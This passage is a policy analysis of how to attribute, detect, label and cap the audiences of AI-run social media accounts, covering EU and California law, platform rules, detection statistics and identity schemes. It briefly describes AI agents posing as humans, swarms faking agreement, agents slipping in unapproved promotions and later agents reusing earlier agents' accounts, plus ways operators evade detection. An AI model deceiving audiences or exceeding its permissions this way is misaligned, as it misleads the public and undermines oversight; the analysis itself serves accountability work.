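Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It divides responsibility between providers, who develop an AI system and offer it or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, who use a system under their authority. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, lists a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

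If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated output in a form that software can read. For systems on the market before 2 August, the marking duty starts on 2 December 2026.

Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. The Commission's definition can include realistic images of people who don't exist but could, so a convincing invented influencer might qualify. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. Superficial checks don't count as review, so the operator in the earlier example, who spent seven and a half seconds on each draft, would struggle to claim this exemption.

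The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) come closest to requiring attribution. They apply the duty to inform people to AI bots on social networks, and they call for AI agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If an account followed this guidance, an assessor could identify its operator from its profile.

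The guidelines are not binding, however. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) also delayed their application until formal adoption in all EU languages. By 5 November, the web page hosting them, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), described them as adopted and offered 23 language versions. The Act itself already applied. A separate code of practice, announced in June in the Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), is voluntary.

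Article 50 also leaves some accounts out. A platform that only distributes other people's posts is not a deployer, though the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to address the risks of deceptive synthetic media. Individuals have no deployer duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, even if they post deepfakes on social media. They lose that exemption if they regularly earn money from the activity.

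The duty to label may therefore begin only when an account starts to earn money from its audience. The invented account in the opening ledger had 70,000 followers after nine months, before it had earned anything. If its operator was a hobbyist, even the sponsor's $4,000 in the last quarter might not count as regular income.

The law is less clear about likes, shares and follows, which an agent can produce without writing anything. *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, which the research organisation GovAI published before the code of practice was complete, argues that Article 50 probably requires labels on an agent's web requests and browser actions because people could mistake its likes for human opinion. The paper also concedes that labels would convey little if most online content came from AI systems.

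California's bot law, in force since July 2019, deals with accounts more directly. As enacted, it defines a bot as an automated account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, produced without a person. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Operators can avoid liability by clearly disclosing that the account is a bot, but they don't have to give a name.

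The California law does not cover an account that pretends to be human only to gain followers, because the account isn't yet selling anything or seeking votes. An operator who approves every post could also argue that the account is not a bot, even if an AI system chooses and writes everything.

X's developer policy has long required automated accounts to state what they are and who is responsible for them. That would be enough to trace these accounts if every operator complied. TikTok requires labels on realistic AI-made content and treats using automation to run many accounts as a sign of spam. Stanusch and colleagues recommend that TikTok also label automated accounts and require them to disclose that they are automated.

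### Linking accounts through what they share

When operators don't disclose their accounts, investigators look for behaviour that independent people would be unlikely to share. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that this method assumes genuine users show some individuality, so a group of accounts without it may be coordinated. Whether the accounts follow each other is weak evidence, because covert groups may have no visible ties (*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, 2025).

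Analysts build a latent coordination network, which connects two accounts whenever they have done the same thing, such as posting the same link or replying to the same post. They can make a separate network for each kind of behaviour, add the networks together with different weights, and search the result for clusters of closely connected accounts.

The strength of a connection depends on how much overlap would occur by chance. If two accounts independently choose *a* and *b* links from a pool of *N*, then on average

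links in common = *a* × *b* ÷ *N*.

Two accounts that each post 20 links from a pool of 10,000 would share 0.04 links on average by chance, so sharing five would be extremely unlikely. But if both belong to fans of a football club and take their links from the 40 articles its website published that month, they would share ten on average even if they are unconnected. An analyst who uses the wrong pool will mistake ordinary fans for coordinated accounts.

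Platforms can also compare records that outsiders can't see, including devices and payment details.

| What the accounts share | Who can see it | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Posts within seconds of each other | Anyone | Both react to the same event or use the same scheduling tool |
| Near-identical videos | Anyone | Both use the same ready-made prompt |
| A device or internet address | The platform | A family, office or university shares it |
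| A bank account for payments | The platform or payment service | An agency collects money for several creators |

As with donations, payment records can help identify the operator, but not if the account has never earned money or is run only for influence.

Similar videos are weaker evidence that accounts share an operator than they were before generative AI. Stanusch and colleagues found that Yapper.so, which sells tools for making viral videos, offers customers ready-made prompts, and that one TikTok account's posts closely matched the site's examples. Two strangers who buy the same prompt can produce almost the same video, so the resemblance may only show that they used the same supplier.

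*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that autonomous agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real information campaigns without direct human control, and notes that not all coordination comes from manipulation. On Moltbook, thousands of agents with different operators followed the same instruction files. A cluster of similar accounts is therefore a reason to investigate, but only logs, payments or other records can show that one operator runs them all.

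### What false matches cost

Even a good test for linking accounts produces many false matches because there are so many possible pairs. Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts, 50 of which belong to one operator. Of the roughly 50 million possible pairs, only 1,225 are true matches. A test that finds 90 per cent of true matches and wrongly links 0.1 per cent of unrelated pairs would produce about 1,100 correct matches and 50,000 false ones, so only about 2 per cent of its matches would be correct.

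A second test with the same error rates would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. Requiring a match on both tests would leave about 990 correct matches and 50 false ones, so 95 per cent would be correct. Independence is hard to achieve, though. Two sisters who share a tablet, a bedtime and a favourite singer could match on device, posting times and hashtags, all for the same innocent reason.

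People wrongly linked to a network can lose their accounts, their followers and their income. YouTube can extend a ban on earning to a person's other channels, so a creator wrongly linked to a stranger's channel could lose income because of the stranger's videos. Schroeder and colleagues expect that people will accuse some real users of being bots, and that some will do so to discredit them.

Missing a match is also harmful, because the operator keeps an audience that nobody has counted. The evidence required should depend on the consequences of a match. A shared hashtag pattern may justify asking two account holders for their records. Deleting their accounts should require evidence much harder to explain innocently, and the holders should have a chance to respond to it.

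### How accurate are bot detectors?

Coordination analysis can miss a single AI-run account, so researchers also build detectors that examine accounts one by one. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a detector for accounts that use language models. The detector combines profile settings, such as language and time zone, with the sequence of the account's actions, and measures how much that sequence can be compressed. If P is a post and R is a repost, the sequence PRPRPRPR shortens to "PR four times". A person's actions over a week are more varied, so their sequence doesn't shorten as much. This measure has some of the same weaknesses as posting intervals.

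*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a survey, reports that adding language models to detectors improved their F1 scores by up to 9 percentage points on TwiBot-22, a collection of Twitter accounts labelled as human or bot. An F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots, with recall, the share of bots that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

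If a detector flags 100 accounts, 80 of them correctly, and misses another 80 bots, its precision is 80 per cent, its recall is 50 per cent and its F1 score is 62 per cent. The 9-point gain is the largest the survey reports and isn't typical. TwiBot-22 dates from 2022, before chatbots like ChatGPT were in wide use, so it can't show how well a detector would recognise an account run by a current model.

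*TeleTwin* (2026) cites a more relevant experiment called BotSim, in which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against a simulated botnet that used a language model. The simulated platform resembled Twitter, and the loss could differ on other platforms. *TeleTwin* simulates channels on Telegram, a messaging service. It observes that most methods for finding coordination still depend on identical links, repeated hashtags, copied text or close timing. Copied text in particular is becoming less useful because a language model can easily reword the same message in many ways.

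Investigators sometimes succeed because an operator was careless. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer identified a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts after some of them posted a chatbot's stock refusals, with phrases such as "as an AI language model". That search would have missed more careful operators.

These results don't provide an error rate for real accounts run by current models. A platform could measure one by recruiting some volunteers who write their own posts and others who let an agent run an account, then counting how many in each group the detector flags. The sample should include people who schedule posts or write in a second language, since a detector may be more likely to mistake them for software.

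In an earlier version of their *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues propose several ways to improve detection. Platforms would scan continuously for unusual coordination, subject to independent audits, and would test their detectors on simulated swarms before elections. Users could install an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm. Where a detector found manipulation, AI agents under human supervision could post watermarked replies. The detector's mistakes would affect both the shields and the replies, so a false match could lead an AI agent to publicly correct a real person.

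They also propose an AI Influence Observatory, backed by the United Nations, that would combine anonymised signals from different platforms and publish a database of verified incidents. Combining signals would address a weakness, since TikTok can't see that an operator's TikTok and X accounts share a device. Schroeder and colleagues favour "pragmatic mechanisms over voluntary compliance" in the abstract of their published article, but the observatory would depend on platforms agreeing to contribute their data, and competing platforms would have little reason to do so without a legal duty.

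### Identifiers for agents and registers of operators

Detection is guesswork about accounts that don't identify themselves. The alternative is to give agents and operators credentials that a platform can check.

An agent identifier is a tag on an agent's actions that links to a record of who built the agent and who operates it. To stop others from copying the tag, the agent's software can sign each request with a secret key, and the platform can check the signature with the matching public key. GovAI argues that labels under Article 50 should work similarly, so that anyone can verify who created them and whether someone has altered them.

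A valid signature proves that someone with the agent's key sent the request, but not that the operator's name in the record is genuine or that the AI wrote the post, since a person could dictate text for the agent to publish. Developers would have to build identifiers into their agents, and platforms would have to check them. Someone who runs open-source software such as OpenClaw on their own computer could leave the identifier out, so an account without one isn't necessarily run by a human.

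The scheme also needs a rule for what counts as the same agent. If an operator replaces an agent's language model but keeps its memory, passwords and 150,000 followers, the agent would count as new, with an inherited audience, under an identifier tied to the model. For valuing an account, it makes more sense to tie the identifier to the operator and the accounts the agent controls.

Privacy is the main objection. If a person's agent uses one identifier everywhere, companies could combine records of what it buys, reads and posts. Separate identifiers for each site would prevent this, but an assessor then couldn't see that the same agent runs accounts on several platforms. A trusted body could hold the links between the identifiers and reveal them only under a court order, though thieves and governments would then have a reason to target that body.

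Operator registration puts the duty on a person or company instead. Before automating an account, the operator gives a verified name to the platform or a regulator. This proves that someone has accepted responsibility, but not that they control the account or have declared all their others. The registered name could also be a front for someone else. An assessor can partly test a declared list by asking the operator to post an agreed phrase from every listed account within a few minutes. A successful test shows that the operator controls those accounts, but it can't reveal any left off the list.

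A public register would also endanger people with good reasons to hide their names, such as a dissident who uses an AI system to disguise a recognisable writing style. US courts protect anonymous political speech, so a compulsory register would probably face a constitutional challenge there. A platform could keep the names private and require them only from large accounts. This would protect most hobbyists and still cover the audiences that matter most, but a leak would expose the anonymous speakers with the most followers.

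### Proving that someone is a real person

A personhood credential lets someone prove that they are one real person without giving a name. In the usual design, an issuer such as a government checks the applicant in person or against an identity document, confirms that they don't already have a credential, and certifies a secret number stored on their phone. The phone then uses a cryptographic proof to show a platform that it holds a certified number without revealing which one. It also calculates a pseudonym:

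pseudonym = *F*(secret number, platform).

The function *F* always gives the same pseudonym for the same person and platform, so the platform could detect and refuse a second account. On another platform the person gets a different pseudonym, and nobody can work out the secret number from either one.

The credential proves that an eligible person is behind an account, but that person could verify the account and then let an agent write the posts. The main benefit is that one operator couldn't open hundreds of verified accounts on the same platform without using other people's credentials. Issuers, platforms and a large share of users would all have to take part before a missing credential was useful evidence about an account.

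The same privacy protection makes the credential less useful for attribution. Because pseudonyms differ between platforms, the credential can't show that an account on TikTok and one on X have the same operator. A system that allowed this comparison would let companies track ordinary people across the internet. Designers therefore have to choose how much anonymity to give up to count one agent's audiences together.

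Schroeder and colleagues support stronger proof of where posts come from but warn that proof of personhood is not enough. Millions of people lack formal identity documents, biometric checks put privacy at risk, and criminals can take over verified accounts. Biometric checks have been contentious in Spain, where the data-protection authority ordered a temporary halt in March 2024 to scanning by World, a project that issues credentials after scanning people's irises. A platform could reduce exclusion by accepting credentials from several issuers, but a person might then obtain one from each unless the issuers compared records.

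People may also rent out their credentials. Some students will verify a stranger's account if it earns them a month's food money, and the resulting network will look like a group of unrelated people. Schroeder and colleagues therefore prioritize regulating the market in fake engagement and influence services. Action against the companies that sell these services wouldn't require ordinary users to prove anything.

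### Accounts that disappear and return

A correct attribution can become outdated when an account is deleted or renamed. By 13 November 2025, 68 of the 383 TikTok accounts that Stanusch and colleagues first identified (17.75 per cent) were inaccessible to logged-out users. The researchers think TikTok probably removed some of them, but they couldn't tell which ones the creators had deleted or renamed instead.

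They had identified the accounts between 1 July and 4 August, so the losses come to roughly 4 to 6 per cent a month. That is close to the 5 per cent monthly risk used earlier to value the invented account. But the operator of a renamed account may still have all its followers, so outsiders probably lose track of accounts faster than operators lose them.

One account that specialised in AI-made videos of explosions and disasters was online on 23 September and inaccessible by 6 October. The researchers then found what appeared to be the same operation under a new username, with its oldest video dated 11 October. The creator had either opened a new account, which would have lost the old followers, or renamed the old one and uploaded everything again, which might have kept them.

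The most prominent account, realscarytok, had more than half a million followers. It posted AI-made footage styled as news reports, sometimes with real broadcasters' logos. By 13 September it had published 1,333 videos and received about 85.4 million views, or roughly 64,000 per video. It became inaccessible on 17 October, and the researchers assume TikTok deleted it for its content.

By then the account had already had most of its influence, since deleting a video doesn't undo its effect on people who have watched it. The operator also had at least two sister accounts, including realpurk. If a tenth of realscarytok's followers also followed one of these, the operator could still have reached 50,000 of them after the deletion.

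An assessor can prepare for this by recording more than a username. Someone who had noted only the name realscarytok would have had very little to follow after 17 October. Many platforms give each account a permanent number, so recording it lets the assessor tell a renamed account from a new one. The assessor should also save the profile's links, sample videos and any mentions of sister accounts while they are still visible.

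## Setting and enforcing a limit on audience size

As of late 2026, no platform, law or AI developer appears to limit how large an audience an AI agent may have. Developers' usage policies ban some ways of gaining an audience, such as fake engagement, and a few platforms restrict AI accounts in other ways.

Xiaohongshu, a Chinese lifestyle platform also called RedNote, in effect sets the cap at zero for fully AI-run accounts. *RedNote targets AI-run accounts with new governance rules* (Li, 2026) reports that the platform bans accounts whose posts come entirely from AI tools, and warns accounts that use such tools occasionally or reduces their distribution. WeChat made a similar change in March 2026. *WeChat Bans AI-Generated Posts as Human Content Creators Get Pushed Aside* (Zheng, 2026) reports that its official accounts may no longer use AI or scripts to replace human creators, with penalties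 ranging from traffic limits to permanent bans. On both platforms, a person who uses AI as an aid can still have an audience of any size, so an operator who approves an agent's drafts in a few seconds each has a strong reason to claim to be the author.

In August 2026 Spotify announced that by default it would not recommend "AI Personas", artist profiles with an AI-generated public identity, except to listeners who follow them. Instagram limits recommendations only for profiles that show an AI-generated person without a label, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026). Both rules depend on the identity a profile presents, so they could apply to a persona like "Emily Hart", which a person ran, but not to an AI agent that posts old railway photographs.

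X limits an account to following 400 new accounts and publishing 2,400 posts a day, according to NewsX. PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026) reports that since February 2026, software may reply to a post through X's developer interface only if the post's author has mentioned or quoted the replying account. These rules slow some ways of attracting followers, but an account can gain a million followers by other means without breaking them.

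### What a limit could count

| What the limit counts | Unit | Who can see it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | Followers on a given day | Anyone, on most platforms | Counts bought and inactive followers, and misses people who see posts through recommendations |
| Monthly reach | Different people who saw a post in 30 days | The platform, and the operator if the platform shares the figure | A viral post can pass the limit before anyone acts |
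| Accounts | Accounts that one agent runs | The operator, and the platform for accounts it has linked | One account can hold millions of followers |
| Conversions | Paid promotions, appeals or token endorsements in a month | Followers see the post, and a payment service sees any payment | Hints and unpaid favours are hard to count |

Monthly reach is the closest of these measures to influence, but outsiders can't check it. Most existing thresholds use follower counts, probably because they are easy to check.

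Counting conversions treats an appeal to 500 people the same as one to five million. The limit could instead apply to total views of paid or fundraising posts. If it were 100,000 views a month, a large account might reach it with one appeal, while a small one could make dozens.

### Who could enforce it

Only the platform can stop an audience from growing, because it controls the follow button and the feed. But it can't see the accounts the same agent runs on other platforms, and it earns advertising revenue from the attention that a cap would reduce. An outside auditor would need access to the platform's audience counts.

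The developer of the language model may see connections between accounts that a platform can't. If an agent writes for TikTok, X and a newsletter through one customer account with the developer, all three sets of text pass through that account. But the developer would have to inspect customers' text to find the connection, and it doesn't know the follower counts unless the agent looks them up. An operator could also switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and the developer would then see none of the text.

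Operators know the most and can act soonest. An operator can program the agent's software to add up its followers each day and stop posting above a set total. That would suit a charity worried about what its own agent might do, but it offers no protection against an operator who wants the audience.

Payment services can see legal names and payments, whichever platform the audience is on. They could hold back a sponsor's fee until the operator has listed every account. But they have no role until somebody pays, so they would have missed the petition in the opening ledger, and people can bypass them by using cryptocurrency. Platforms therefore have to be the main enforcers of a limit on audience size, and payment services can help only with paid conversions.

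### The price of another account

Suppose a platform allows each account *C* followers, and an agent has *N* accounts that nobody has linked to each other. If every account is at the cap, the agent holds

audience = *N* × *C* − overlap,

where the overlap is the number of repeat follows by people who follow more than one of the accounts. With a cap of 10,000, 15 accounts have 150,000 follows between them. If 20,000 are repeats, the accounts reach 130,000 different people. At the same rate of overlap, 18 accounts would be enough to reach the 150,000 people that the invented agent reached with one.

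Extra accounts are cheap to open. Platforms commonly confirm a new account by texting a code to a phone number, and a grey market sells these verifications. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a verification in 197 countries for more than 500 platforms. The table uses average prices for the year to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025.

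| Average price of one verification | Cost of 18 | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| X or Instagram, $0.10 | $1.80 | $1,000 |
| TikTok, $0.11 | $1.98 | $1,100 |
| WhatsApp, $1.02 | $18.36 | $10,200 |
| All platforms, United States, $0.26 | $4.68 | $2,600 |
| All platforms, Japan, $4.93 | $88.74 | $49,300 |

When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21 per cent of attempts succeeded with one large provider and over 90 per cent with another. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, then at 26 cents an attempt and a 21 per cent success rate, each successful verification costs $1.24, and 18 cost about $22. That is less than 1 per cent of the $2,640 the invented agent spent in its year.

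This money buys only empty accounts. At the success rate in AI Forensics' TikTok study, where 36 per cent of accounts had passed 10,000 followers, an operator would have to start at least 50 accounts to get 18 to the cap. Verifying 50 accounts costs $5.50, but all 50 also need posts. Opening *N* accounts is therefore very cheap, but building a total audience of *N* × *C* is not. An operator who already has a reliable way of gaining followers could, however, repeat it across accounts.

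Splitting an audience across more accounts leaves more evidence that one operator runs them all. Eighteen accounts form 153 pairs. If each pair had an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing a shared device or bank account, the chance that at least one pair would reveal it is 79 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for an operator with two accounts. A low cap might therefore expose more operators than a high one, because they would have to split their audiences further. But it would also bring many more ordinary accounts under the rule and produce more false matches among them.

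Platforms already forbid much of this. X (2025) prohibits mass-registering fake accounts, but buying a verification for X costs ten cents. The Cambridge team argues that regulating SIM cards would raise the price, and in April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, which are banks of SIM cards that supply verification codes. Higher prices could deter someone who needs 10,000 accounts but would hardly affect someone who needs 18, even at the prices charged in Japan.

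National rules are also easy to get around on platforms that don't show an account's country of registration. When Russia banned third-party registrations, vendors stopped selling Russian verifications but kept selling those from other countries.

### Rules that already depend on size

| Rule | Threshold | Does it cap size? |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp forwarding | Five chats at a time, or one for highly forwarded messages | No, it limits one act of sharing |
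| WhatsApp groups | 256 members in 2019 | Yes, for each group |
| Real-name display in China | 500,000 or 1 million followers | No, but an account that refuses may lose reach |
| Italy's influencer rules | 500,000 followers or 1 million average monthly views | No, it attaches duties |

In July 2018 WhatsApp limited forwarding to 20 chats at a time. It tested a limit of five in India, where rumours about child abduction had led to lynchings, and extended that limit worldwide in January 2019 (Fortune, 2019). In April 2020 it restricted highly forwarded messages to one chat at a time.

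WhatsApp credited the five-chat limit with a 25 per cent fall in forwarded messages, according to The Jakarta Post's *Spread of viral WhatsApp messages drops by 70%* (2020). The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020) reports the company's claim that highly forwarded messages fell by 70 per cent within two weeks of the one-chat limit. Both figures come from the company's own before-and-after comparisons, and the second covers the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, when messaging habits were changing quickly.

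Outside researchers found weaker effects. Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, modelled a message as an infection that people catch and later pass on, using images from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They found that the five-chat limit could delay a message significantly but couldn't stop a highly viral one. A delay may still be useful, because about 80 per cent of the images they tracked across several groups disappeared within two days.

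In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 Brazilian groups and concluded that users could easily get around WhatsApp's forwarding restrictions. WhatsApp had flagged some content as forwarded many times, but 59 per cent of the duplicates of that content lacked the flag. An audience cap has a similar weakness because it can miss an agent that reappears under a new account name.

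WhatsApp's limit on group size is a true cap, and enforcing it doesn't require anyone to decide who is an AI. Forwarding weakened the cap by letting people send one message to several groups at once. A message forwarded to five full groups could reach up to 1,280 people, and one forwarded to 20 full groups could reach up to 5,120. Facebook has long had a similar limit of 5,000 friends for personal profiles, and people who want a larger audience open a page.

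In October 2023, six platforms in China began to require accounts with more than 500,000 or 1 million followers to show the real names of their holders or financial backers, according to China Daily's *Social media influencers required to display full real names on accounts*. Weibo first applied the requirement to accounts covering subjects such as finance, law and healthcare, and Global Times reports that it promised to show names only with users' consent. But Weibo and WeChat also put pressure on influencers to consent by saying that those who refused might lose traffic and revenue, according to TechNode's *Influential bloggers lose anonymity on China's social platforms* (2023). The requirement therefore works partly as a limit on reach for accounts that refuse.

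The platforms did not act entirely by choice, although Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking project, describes the measure as platform-led. Weibo's policy followed new rules from China's internet regulator, and South China Morning Post's *Crackdown on anonymous Chinese social media accounts heightens concerns over privacy* reports that the platforms had repeatedly raised concerns with the authorities. The duty to name a financial backer would be useful for AI-run accounts, where the operator may matter more than whoever opened the account.

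Italy also sets no maximum audience size. Communications regulator AGCOM's *Linee guida volte a garantire il rispetto delle disposizioni del Testo unico* (2025) applies to influencers who pass either of two thresholds on a single platform, and then binds them on every platform they use. Their duties cover advertising, child protection, copyright and human dignity. The definition of an influencer includes companies and people who publish through virtual characters, so the operator of an AI persona can qualify. Influencers who qualify must join a public register, and the first deadline was 5 February 2026, according to AGCOM's *FAQ*. Biondi reports in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore that fines can reach €600,000.

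The threshold for views could matter more than the one for followers. The invented account ended its year with 150,000 followers, less than a third of Italy's threshold. But its 11.9 million views from July to December average nearly two million a month, which would pass the threshold for views if all those views were on one platform. For Italy's rules to apply, the account would also need a significant audience in Italy and a commercial purpose.

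Under the commercial condition, an operator who builds an audience for political ends and earns nothing from it could stay outside the rules however large the audience grows. AGCOM also applies the thresholds to each platform separately, so someone with 400,000 followers on each of three platforms may fall below them despite having 1.2 million follows in total.

### Lawful speech, honest projects and viral posts

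A hard cap restricts readers as well as the account. Under a cap of 100,000 followers, for example, someone who searched for a lawful account by name could not follow it if 100,000 other people already had. In the United States, a law imposing such a cap would probably face a First Amendment challenge, since an AI-run account may carry its operator's speech. The First Amendment restrains the government, so a platform could still adopt a cap itself.

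A softer cap would do less harm. Once an account reached the limit, the platform would stop recommending it to new people but still let anyone who looked for it follow. Spotify treats AI Personas in a similar way, regardless of audience size.

Much of the burden of a cap would fall on honest AI projects, because accounts that name their agent and operator are the easiest to count. X's *Developer Agreement* lists separate earthquake accounts for different places as an example of permitted automation. If one agent ran ten of these with 50,000 different followers each, a cap of 100,000 across all its accounts would exclude four-fifths of the people who wanted warnings. An exemption for public-information accounts would fix that, but someone would have to decide which accounts qualify. Many honest projects are much smaller. Claude Opus 4.5's newsletter has about 2,100 subscribers, well below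 even a cap of 10,000.

A cap can also discourage disclosure. An AI persona on Instagram keeps its full reach if it is labelled, and an unlabelled one can regain its recommendations by adding the label. On Spotify, however, a persona loses recommendations whether it discloses itself or Spotify identifies it. The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles* reports that Spotify reviews the profiles with the largest audiences first. The operator of a small persona therefore has good reason not to disclose it. A cap that applied only to declared agents would create the same incentive.

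A cap on followers does not prevent viral posts, since an account far below the limit can still reach a large audience with one post. A cap on reach could address this if the platform paused recommendations as soon as the number of people reached hit the limit, though people could still share the post themselves.

But if the cap counted views, people would have a new way to harm a rival, by buying fake views for the rival's account. The Cambridge page cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought some 90,000 fake views. At that price, pushing an account past a limit of one million views would cost about €111. The platform would have to remove fake views before applying the limit and give operators a quick way to appeal.

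### Approving conversions instead

Another option is to set no limit on audience size and require a person to approve each conversion. In the opening ledger, the agent took one sponsorship, made one petition appeal and swapped reposts 22 times. At ten minutes each, approving these 24 decisions would take four hours a year. A person with so few decisions is also less likely to approve them without thinking than one who has to review 40 drafts a day.

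The approver should see the exact wording, who is paying, what the account is asking followers to do and when the permission expires. The software should prevent the agent from accepting a fee or posting a donation link without that permission. Blotato, which sells posting software, compared the rules of ten platforms and found that TikTok and Pinterest already go further by requiring the account owner to choose each post, while five let an agent publish without that step.

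Requiring the operator's approval protects against an agent that starts selling or fundraising unprompted. It would probably have made little difference in the best-known cases, because Andy Ayrey himself prompted Truth Terminal's endorsement of the GOAT token and a person ran the "Emily Hart" business. If the operator stands to gain, the approver has to be someone else who holds none of the token and gets no share of the fee.

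An agent can influence people without making a request. One that mostly posts recipes and occasionally praises a policy may never make an appeal that anyone has to approve. A swarm of personas that fakes agreement could avoid the approval rule in the same way.

An agent could also drop hints that its operator doesn't recognise as promotion. An assessor can test for this by giving a random sample of posts to reviewers who don't know which ones had approval. If they find six unapproved promotions in a sample of 300 from an account's 3,000 posts, the estimate for the whole account is 60, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 28 to 129.

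For an honest operator, requiring approval for conversions is better than capping the audience, because it adds little burden and leaves ordinary posts alone. Neither rule will restrain an operator who hides accounts unless someone can link them. Platforms could therefore combine approval with duties for large accounts. Once an account passed a size threshold, its operator would privately give the platform a verified name and a list of accounts, and accept an independent approver for conversions. The platform would stop recommending the account until the operator complied.

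The 500,000-follower threshold used in China and Italy would be a reasonable starting point for national audiences, but it is much too high for local ones. An account followed by 5,000 voters in one town could affect that town's election more than a national account with 500,000 followers.

### When an agent is retired, sold or replaced

An agent's followers remain after it stops working, so an operator who retires an agent should tell them, then either close the account, leave it as an archive or hand it to a named person. The operator should also cancel scheduled posts and change every password the agent knew, to prevent later agents from reusing its accounts. Later agents did reuse earlier agents' accounts in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. A mailing list still works after the account is gone, so the operator should delete it unless the subscribers have agreed to another use.

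Xiaohongshu's campaign against AI-run accounts also targets account trading, according to TechNode's *Xiaohongshu targets AI-managed accounts in push to clean up content* (2026). But a buyer can avoid a ban on selling accounts by acquiring the company that runs the account, which requires no change of password. The rules should therefore apply whenever control of an account changes, regardless of how the deal is labeled.

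After a sale, the new operator should tell followers who now runs the account. The default heavily affects how many followers the buyer keeps. If people stay unless they object, nearly all 150,000 of the invented account's followers will stay, including the inactive ones. If they have to confirm, and a third of the 90,000 active followers do, the buyer keeps 30,000. Requiring confirmation is fairer to followers but would destroy the value of most small accounts. A reasonable compromise is to keep the followers and bar all conversions for the first three months, so that people have time to notice the change and leave.

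Any cap should count a bought audience immediately. Under a cap of 100,000 followers, an agent with 80,000 that buys an account with 50,000 different followers is 30,000 over. The platform could stop recommending both accounts until the total falls to the cap, which is gentler than removing followers.

Replacing an agent's language model shouldn't reset the count, or an operator could escape the cap with every upgrade. If the operator and the purpose stay the same, the account can keep its audience, with a short notice about the new model. If the new agent turns a railway-photograph account into an election account, followers should get the same notice and the same three months as after a sale. In either case, approvals for planned conversions should lapse, because the approver based them on the old agent's behaviour.
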